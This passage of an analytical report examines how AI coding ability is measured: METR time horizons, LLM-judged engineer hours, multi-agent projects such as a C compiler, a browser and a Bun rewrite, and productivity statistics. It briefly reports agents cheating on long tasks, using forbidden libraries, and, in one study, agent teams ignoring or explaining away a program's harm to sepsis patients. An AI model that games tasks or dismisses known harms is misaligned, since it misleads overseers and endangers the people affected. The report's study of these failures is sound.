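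Other choices make the times too short. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that people could use language models for help on RE-Bench, the part of the suite about AI research. METR also leaves out failed attempts. If two of four engineers give up on a task, the times of the other two make it look easier than it was. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures would raise AI models' time horizons by 28 to 47%.

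### From human times to a time horizon

METR runs each agent six times on each task, and software scores the results. It then fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the number of minutes the task takes people, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. When the chance of success is 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

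For a hypothetical agent with an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by 45%.

| Time the task takes people | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

This agent's 50% time horizon is 2 hours 8 minutes, but its 80% time horizon is only 26 minutes. By the same formula, its 99% time horizon is about 38 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could change the result. A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised would still care a great deal about the 99% horizon.

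GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes means it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 4 minutes. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and doesn't depend on how long the agent works. METR says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

When an agent has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, it often succeeds every time on some of them and fails every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite, where an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

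Whether repeated attempts succeed independently matters to anyone planning to run thousands of copies of an AI system. If every attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would solve 97% of tasks. With results like GPT-5's, no number of attempts would solve more than about two thirds of them.

### The newest time horizons

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours. That month, Cotra guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

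*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It says the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles every 3.6 months, which would be about a tenfold increase each year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data before the latest update gave a doubling time of 129 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

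The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks that long and the agent solved most of the others. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting error, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

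In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks to METR's suite. Newsroom America reports that the human times for these tasks are estimates, so the working-week figure relies more on expert judgement than the 2025 horizons did.

ErnestScribbler used METR's data to test how much errors in the human times could matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon were 40 hours, the true one could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

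ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than METR estimated, and the true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows.

### Why the method breaks down on long tasks

Measuring how long people take gets expensive as tasks get longer. At an assumed $100 an hour, four attempts at a month-long task (160 hours) would cost $64,000. A set of 30 such tasks would cost about $1.9 million, and failed attempts would add to that. Year-long tasks would cost about twelve times as much, and at the current rate of growth, the agents' time horizon would grow tenfold before the engineers finished.

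When there are few long tasks, a handful of results can also distort the whole curve. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in early 2025, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the curve. METR had only six samples in that range, mostly from cybersecurity contests.

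AI systems also sometimes cheat. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR checks for cheating and rescores the runs it catches, but any it misses lengthen the measured time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal jumps in the horizon represent equal progress. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off, or rises unusually fast, somewhere beyond 30 hours.

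Some work has no single length, and this is the difficulty that matters most for a claim about thousands of programmers. METR counts something as one task only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A large program falls between a single task and a set of independent ones. If ten engineers build one in six months, it takes 60 person-months but six calendar months. One engineer might need less than 60 months because they wouldn't have to coordinate with anyone, or more because they would lack the others' specialist knowledge. Nobody could measure how long one person would take to write a system as large as OS/360.

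Some critics doubt that any finite time horizon could be long enough for an agent to replace a staff of programmers. Programmers maintain a company's software for as long as the company uses it, and an agent with a 50% time horizon of one year would still fail about half the jobs that take people a year. Companies divide work into smaller pieces, so agents might not need a horizon as long as the whole project. But if a project consists of 20 week-long pieces and an agent has an independent 50% chance of completing each, its chance of getting all 20 right the first time is about one in a million. A senior programmer would have to choose the pieces well, and somebody would have to find the ones that failed.

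Horizons may also be much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Redwood Research had estimated the gap on AI companies' internal tasks at only two or three times.

Naam's comparison has two weaknesses. The METR-style figures are projected from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would cut the invented agent's 80% horizon from 26 minutes to about 5. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss, and METR's own tests gave similar evidence. When METR asked models to design new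 AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Shorter assignments might not help with that weakness.

### Estimating the hours behind OpenAI's Codex

LLM judges let researchers study work that engineers have already finished, without paying anyone to repeat it. Epoch AI used this approach on the public repository for OpenAI's Codex, collecting 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 and then focusing on 41 core contributors.

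Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each pull request's title, description and commit messages, along with a sample of the code. Each model estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who already knew the program would need to make the same change alone and without AI. The prompt specified that the estimate should include design, testing and debugging but not meetings or time spent waiting for review. The prompt also included a warning against judging by size, since renaming something across 500 lines is quick, while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day.

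Epoch took the median of the three estimates and divided it equally among the days on which the contributor had saved commits for that pull request. Adding up each person's hours for each day gave these results:

| Period | Days of work | Judged at 12 hours or more | Judged at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
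| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column matters because no one can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day. Epoch's headline compares 8% with 2% a year earlier, but that 2% represents only two days. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline, at about 0.9% of days. The share then rose roughly ninefold in six months, so the change is unlikely to be chance.

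A day's work judged to take 24 hours equals the work of three programmers in an ordinary eight-hour day, and on three quarters of days the total was below 12 hours. These figures leave out the engineers' work outside the repository, but they are far below a thousand programmers' work per engineer.

The model judges' estimates were much more consistent on which pull requests were bigger than on how long they would take. For the typical pull request, the highest time estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were twice the judges' median, the share of days in the latest quarter that pass the 24-hour mark would be 25% rather than 8%. In a test of 20 pull requests, giving the models more time to reason or access to all the code barely changed the estimates, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

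Commit dates could also create false impossible days, because an engineer who worked on a change for a week and saved it in a single commit would appear to have done it all in one day. Epoch had no independent record of working hours to check for this. It treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time AI saved.

### METR's study of Claude Code transcripts

METR had developed the method by analysing 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical employees produced in January 2026. A transcript records the user's requests and the agent's failures as well as the finished code. It can also be used to estimate how long the person spent.

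METR measured the time people spent working with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. To estimate the time without AI, GPT-4o summarised each transcript and GPT-5 judged how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results. GPT-5 had to ignore failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs the agent had introduced. If somebody typed in 12 windows, or two hours, and GPT-5 estimated eight hours of unaided work, the time saving was fourfold.

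The seven employees' average time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may therefore raise output, although people might also give the extra agents less valuable work.

METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 human estimates. On average the two were within a factor of two or three of each other, and the judge's estimate was usually higher. Four people estimated how long their own sessions would have taken without AI, and a fifth person based estimates on finished pull requests and the requests that led to them. Nobody was timed doing the work without AI, so the check shows only that the judge's estimates are roughly in line with engineers' estimates, and both could be wrong in the same way.

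METR regards the savings as a soft upper bound on uplift. In the small sample where it could check, work that the employee wouldn't have done without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If that work had no value, a tenfold saving would mean an uplift of only about 5.3 times. People also use agents mainly where they expect them to help. Someone who spends half the day in meetings and works four times as fast in the other half gets only 2.5 times as much done overall. The method for counting time with AI may inflate the savings further, because ten minutes spent reading the agent's code without typing don't count. Trials that compare engineers working with and without AI avoid some of these problems.

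### How fast was the agent that rebuilt gotree?

In MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a job that Epoch AI thinks would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. With 40-hour weeks and an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the comparison looks like this:

| Human time | Working hours | Agent's speed advantage | Cost of the engineer | Agent's cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
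| 2 weeks | 80 | 6 times | $8,000 | 32 times |
| 6 weeks | 240 | 17 times | $24,000 | 96 times |
| 10.5 weeks | 420 | 30 times | $42,000 | 167 times |
| 17 weeks | 680 | 49 times | $68,000 | 271 times |

The agent was much cheaper whichever estimate is right, since $251 pays for only two and a half hours of the engineer's time. A superhuman coder has to be 30 times as fast, and the agent was that fast only if the same work would take a person at least 10.5 weeks.

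The superhuman coder must also be 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. If Epoch's range describes a typical engineer and the best engineer is four times as fast, the agent is only 12 times as fast as the best engineer, even using the 17-week estimate.

The agent compares better in calendar time, because it works through nights and weekends. An agent that never stopped could do 12 jobs like gotree in a week, which would take an engineer 24 to 204 weeks. At that rate, between 49 and 417 agents would match 10,000 programmers, if every job was as suitable as this one and every attempt succeeded.

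Timing engineers on gotree itself would narrow the range. Each attempt would cost between $8,000 and $68,000 in wages, and Epoch would need several for every program in the benchmark.

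## Testing whether many agents together produce more than one

The estimate that 49 to 417 agents could match 10,000 programmers assumed that every job was separate. A company that gives 100 agents 100 unrelated bugs will fix them about 100 times as fast as with one agent, if it has enough computing power and can check the results. But the parts of a large program have to fit together, so the agents writing them have to coordinate. At some point an extra agent may add nothing, or even hinder the others.

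### Brooks's law for people and for copies

Brooks described this problem in human teams in *The Mythical Man-Month*. His rule, now called Brooks's law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". The reasons are the same ones that make the person-month unreliable: some work can't be divided, training newcomers takes time from people who already know the project, and a bigger team has more pairs of people who have to coordinate. By Brooks's formula of *n*(*n* − 1)/2, 10 workers form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500.

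The table assumes that every pair spends one minute a week coordinating and that everyone works 40 hours.

| Workers | Pairs | Time each worker spends coordinating | Output, in full-time programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 minutes | 10 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 16.7 hours | 584 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 20 hours | 600 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 33.3 hours | 334 |

Beyond about 1,200 workers, each added worker takes more time from the others than they contribute. At 2,401, nobody has time left to program. Companies avoid this by having people report to managers. If 999 workers talk only to one lead, there are only 999 links, but the lead can become a bottleneck, and two workers may make incompatible choices without finding out.

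Work that can't be divided limits copies of a model as much as it limits people. Training new team members is less of a burden with copies, because a copy can learn about the project from written notes without taking up a colleague's time. Communication is still a burden, since every message fills part of a copy's context window. Identical copies given the same information also tend to pick the same task, which people do less often.

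### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

All of this came up when 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler at Anthropic in early 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could compile the Linux operating system for three processor families. The 186,000-line version that Zhao and colleagues tested was presumably a later one, since Carlini planned to keep the agents working on it.

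No agent led the team. Each agent chose a task and claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder, so the others would choose different tasks. It then worked on its own copy of the program, merged its changes with everyone else's and began a new session. A few agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

Using many agents worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, and having 16 agents didn't help because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

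Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an existing C compiler. A new test compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the agents' compiler had compiled some of those files incorrectly, so different agents could look for different bugs. A team writing a new kind of program would have no finished version to substitute for the missing parts.

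Carlini let the agents run without supervision but put a lot of work into their environment, including finding test suites, writing scripts to check the results, watching for repeated mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. Carlini also specified some of the compiler's design. This mix of autonomy and human input may be why Greenblatt described the work as almost entirely autonomous while Zhao and colleagues described it as supervised.

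The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, was generally impressed. He thought AI had automated the implementation, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

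At the assumed wage of $100 an hour, $20,000 would pay one engineer for five weeks, which is very little time to write a compiler that can build Linux. The project is therefore good evidence that agents are cheap, but we can learn little from it about how much 16 agents add, because Carlini doesn't report how far one agent would have got with the same budget.

### Thousands of agents and a web browser

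Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, tried much larger teams. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents had written more than a million lines of a web browser, FastRender, in close to a week. Lin later told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that up to about 2,000 agents had run at once.

Cursor's early attempts at dividing the work among agents failed. All agents had equal status and used a shared file to record who was doing what. A lock let only one agent edit the file at a time, and agents often failed to release it. Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that 20 agents did only as much work as one to three. Removing the lock reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

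In the final design, a planner agent divided the project into areas and gave each to another planner, which could divide its area again. Worker agents carried out individual tasks without communicating with each other and reported to the planner that had set the task. Cursor also tried having one agent check and merge everything, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed that agent.

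Requiring every commit to be free of errors slowed the team too. A single typo could stop all the agents, and many would rush to fix it at once. Cursor therefore let agents commit code with small errors, assuming other agents would soon fix them. Lin says the number of errors stayed low and steady. But if a program nearly always contains an error somewhere, it may almost never compile.

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) tried to compile Cursor's browser and got 34 errors, then went back through 100 commits without finding one that compiled cleanly. DigitalToday, citing The Register, reported an 88% task failure rate in the project's repository, though some developers got the browser to compile after fixing bugs or changing the build instructions. DigitalToday also quoted Oliver Medhurst, an engineer who has worked on browsers,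 as saying that the rival projects Servo and Ladybird achieve more with under a million lines of code.

In the interview with Willison a week later, Lin used the browser to load Wikipedia and CNN, and the pages were usable but slow. JavaScript, which most modern sites need, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing the code for it. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had written that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

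Nobody steered the agents during a run, but people used what they learned from each run to rewrite the instructions for the next. An early version had a structure that could never have supported a full browser. Agents also used existing libraries for work they were supposed to do themselves, including much of the page layout, until Cursor listed the libraries they weren't allowed to use.

Cursor didn't publish the cost. Willison reproduced a screen from one of its machines, which showed that the agents there had generated 514 million tokens in 46 hours, nearly four times the output of the entire C compiler project. At the peak, Cursor would have needed about seven such machines.

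The critic embedding-shapes then built a browser with a single Codex agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, says it took three days and 20,000 lines, used no outside Rust packages and displayed web pages. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines, so counting lines would credit its larger team of agents with 80 times the output. This isn't a controlled comparison, because FastRender was attempting more and a person guided the single agent throughout.

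### Larger and later runs

In July 2026, Cursor compared its old scaffold with a new one by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the source code or internet access. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports results on a hidden test suite for four combinations of models. After four hours, the new scaffold's programs passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and the old one's passed between 11% and 77%. All four of the new scaffold's programs eventually passed every test.

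With the model Grok 4.5, the old scaffold produced 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times the pace of the new one. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents made incompatible changes to the same code, and 1,173 agents worked on a single file. The new scaffold had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, partly because agents recorded their decisions in shared design documents and a neutral agent settled disputes, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

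These results show how much coordination matters, but Cursor compared two scaffolds rather than different numbers of agents, and it didn't publish a graded result for one agent working alone. The runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565, and most of that difference came from the price of the models doing the routine work.

The best example of a large team of agents producing something people use is the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript. A prerelease version of Claude Fable 5 used 64 agents to translate Bun from the language Zig into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents at first shared one working copy and ran commands that disrupted each other's unfinished work. The developer banned those commands and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own working copy.

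The project took 11 days and produced more than a million lines. Anthropic, which employs the developer, says the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before the merge. Nineteen faults appeared afterwards, and the company has fixed them all. Anthropic has shipped the new version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) writes that "barely anyone noticed". The estimated cost of $165,000 would pay one engineer for about 41 weeks at $100 an hour. To match that price, the engineer would have to translate about 13,000 of the original 535,000 lines every week. But the old program and a test suite with a million checks gave the project an exact specification.

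In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of agents had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard compiled and checked the code, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The project took 11 days and used dozens of agents, a researcher to direct them and a special platform for dividing up proofs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt in November, in which 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours without the researcher or the platform.

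The larger team was about nine times as fast and used a third as many output tokens, but the extra agents don't explain all of the improvement. The larger team also ran a newer model and started with 47 results that the first team had already proved. Its instructions listed 60 statements to prove, which left it less planning to do.

The second run also shows how far a large team can fall below its theoretical speed. It used a third of the original 6 billion tokens, which works out to about 19 tokens a second for each of 1,000 agents over 28.7 hours. That is little more than twice the human thinking speed that Epoch AI assumed, whereas the 200,000 copies in *AI 2027* think at 30 times human speed. The average includes any time agents spent waiting for the proof checker or for new tasks.

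### Single agents and teams on the same tasks

To isolate the effect of teamwork, researchers have to give the same tasks to single agents and to teams. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) did this with 50 tasks, each of which was to build a web application from a written description. In a team, a lead agent could pass work to up to five subagents at once. Vals AI tested two models at medium and maximum effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons. The score is the share of tests the finished application passes when another agent clicks through it.

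| Model and effort | Score: single, team | Cost per application: single, team | Median time: single, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, 84.9% | $1.22, $3.07 | 12 min, 12 min |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, 90.4% | $4.82, $8.54 | 38 min, 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, 91.2% | $4.08, $9.10 | 20 min, 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, 93.2% | $23.77, $122 | 75 min, 174 min |

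Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Vals AI compared teams with single agents four times, and only the 7.3-point gain for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. If teams made no difference, a gap that large would appear about once in 200 comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even with four comparisons. Raising a single Sol agent to maximum effort improved the score more than adding a team did, but it also cost more and took three times as long.

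Teams didn't reliably save time either. Sol at maximum effort had the largest speedup, with the team working 1.4 times as fast as a single agent. Under the square-root rule that the AI Futures Project uses for parallel work, a lead and five subagents would be about 2.4 times as fast as one agent. Opus's teams were slower than its single agents because the lead usually had subagents work in successive waves, some building and others testing. Most of the teams' extra cost came from subagents rereading the description and their own earlier work with every request.

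These results don't rule out useful gains from teams. Vals AI ran each setup only once, and the interval for Opus at maximum effort runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Most single agents already scored around 90%, which left little room for improvement. The applications were also small enough for one agent to build in 12 to 75 minutes. Teams have more to offer on programs too big for one agent to keep track of, and Lin suspects this benefit matters more than working in parallel.

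### Who checks the whole program

Splitting a program among agents can also leave none of them responsible for whether the whole program works. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on two programming tasks. In each team, a manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other.

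For one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals for the test patients, so the agents had to choose which mattered more. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With two of the older models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points.

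The teams' programs did better on the cost goal because missing more cases saved money. But the records suggest that the teams hadn't simply weighed the goals differently. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix the problem when they did notice. Agents often ignored a problem outside their own part, explained it away or left it to somebody else.

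The average gap on this task across all the models was 24 points. It shrank to 18 when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, to 17 when they added whether any had noticed the harm, and to 4 when they added whether any had tried to fix it. Not trying to fix known problems therefore seems to have contributed more to the gap than not testing the whole program, though how much each factor appears to explain depends on the order in which the researchers added them.

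Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. These teams caught more sepsis cases than ordinary teams, by an average of 32 points, and slightly more than single agents.

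The other task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, gave weaker support. The gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. The same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents in the study were Claude models.

Cursor found something similar when its agents of equal status avoided the hard parts of the browser. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole program is practical in a team of nine, but in a team of 1,000 that agent couldn't read everything the others wrote and would need other agents to check most of it.

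### What a scaling test would plot

A proper scaling test would give the same project to teams of different sizes, doubling from 1 agent to 64, with the same model and scaffold. Researchers would time how long each team took to reach a fixed standard, which should include code quality as well as hidden tests, and plot speed against the number of agents. If 64 agents were 64 times as fast as one, speed would be rising in proportion to team size, while an eightfold speedup would fit the square-root rule. The point where the curve flattened or turned down would show where extra agents stop helping.

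The researchers would also have to control how much computing power the agents use. Giving every team the same total budget shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power. Giving every agent the same budget shows how much a company gains by paying for more agents. Either way, the test should include a single agent with the largest team's budget, which it could use for extra reasoning or several attempts.

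The project has to be small enough for one agent to finish, so that the teams can be compared with a single agent, and large enough to divide. Gotree, the bioinformatics toolkit in MirrorCode, might be suitable, since one agent rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Five runs at each of the seven team sizes would cost about $9,000 if a team run cost no more than a single-agent run, and about $45,000 if every run cost five times as much.

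As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public graph of this kind for coding teams of more than a few dozen agents. Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of nine with single agents, and Vals AI's teams were smaller. According to Martin, Anthropic tried teams of 100 on one shared machine, but more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The 100-agent runs would make a poor comparison with the 1,000 agents that each had a separate machine.

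Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from the available experiments that the gains from adding agents shrink rapidly on harder problems and may stop altogether. Naam acknowledges that the data are limited, and extrapolates the curves from 100 agents to a billion. Naam also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. Experiments need chips as well as code, so the 60% figure probably understates how much more programming the agents did.

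Naam does think that more agents help people get through many problems faster. Much of what thousands of programmers do is work through many problems, so his argument weakens forecasts of research breakthroughs more than claims about the volume of routine coding. The 200,000 copies in *AI 2027* are still about 100 times as many agents as Cursor ran at its peak on a single program.

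## Counting code, releases and jobs in companies that use agents

If agents already did the work of thousands of extra programmers, companies that use them would either finish much more software or employ far fewer programmers. Researchers can check both using company records of how much code engineers write and how many tasks they close, app store listings of released software, and government surveys of how many people have programming jobs.

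The easiest measures of output are also the furthest from what customers pay for.

| Measure | What it misses | How it can rise without more useful software |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Whether anyone needs the code | Wordy or duplicated code |
| Pull requests | The size and value of each change | Splitting one change into several |
| Closed tasks | How hard each task was | Writing smaller tasks |
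| Releases | How much is new in each version | Publishing small updates more often |
| Users | How much the software is worth to them | Advertising |
| Revenue | Free software and software for internal use | Raising prices |

Agents make line counts even less reliable, because they tend to write longer code than people do. Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in code per engineer therefore doesn't mean the company finishes eight times as much software. Revenue comes closest to measuring what software is worth, but it responds slowly and depends on much besides programming. If every company in a market gets the same agents, competition may lower prices, so revenue may stay flat even though output has risen.

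### From 17 times the code to 1.3 times the releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several of these levels for more than 100,000 developers, using public GitHub records and Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the programmer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and return a pull request.

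The researchers matched each developer who took up a tool with another who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would have included many people who were using AI in private. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after a developer took up the tool.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
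|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

The last column adds the separate effects, although they come from different groups of developers. The table has no release figure for autonomous agents because these agents can't publish a release themselves.

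A company with 1,000 such developers could claim the output of 17,300 programmers by counting lines of code, 2,800 by counting commits, or 1,300 by counting releases.

The release figure is also the least certain. It covers only developers who had published releases before they started using the tool, and it varies widely between tools. Developers who started using Claude Code published 29% more releases, while those who started using GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex published about as many as before. Claude Code's users may have been more skilled to begin with.

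The averages also give a hobbyist as much weight as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their gains of 100% and 10% average 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, so total output probably rose by less than the table suggests.

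Developers may take up a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who started using Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. These developers' commits settled about 23% above the old level, compared with 109% for interactive agents, so busy periods can't explain most of the agents' gain.

Releases can increase without an increase in use. Before agents became common, developers released 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month on Apple's App Store, and by April 2026 they were releasing about 100,000. But each month's new apps together got no more ratings in their first three months than earlier groups had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't rise either. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more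 time for apps than before. App store counts also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell directly to other companies.

### The part of the work that doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law can explain how so much extra code leads to so few extra releases. If writing code takes a share *p* of the work on a release, and agents make that part *s* times as fast, the number of releases rises by a factor of:

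1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 25 of them spent writing code. Agents that write code ten times as fast cut the total to 77.5 hours, so the team can publish 1.29 times as many releases. Even if agents wrote code instantly, the total would fall only to 75 hours, allowing 1.33 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues' results fit this example. If developers who produced 17.3 times as much code also wrote it 17.3 times as fast, the 1.3-fold rise in releases implies that coding used to be about a quarter of the work. Lines of code probably overstate the speedup, and using the 2.8-fold rise in commits instead puts coding's share at about 36%.

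The law assumes that the other 75 hours stay the same, but agents can increase or reduce them. Suppose 15 of those hours go on code review. If agents write the code instantly but reviewing it takes twice as long, the release needs 90 hours and output rises by only 11%. If agents take over the review as well, the release needs 60 hours and output rises by 67%.

Demirer and colleagues also fitted a more detailed model to the autocomplete results. In this model, each stage from lines of code to releases combines the previous stage's output with more human work, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Even unlimited code would then raise releases by only about 9% if people got no help with the later stages. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help with some of the later work.

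### A bottleneck in code review

Chen and Stratton found a similar loss inside companies, using records from January 2021 to March 2026 supplied by Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Security checks, legal approval and trials delay the adoption of AI tools much longer at some firms than at others, so the firms still waiting give an idea of what would have happened at the adopters without the tools. This comparison assumes that early adopters weren't already growing faster.

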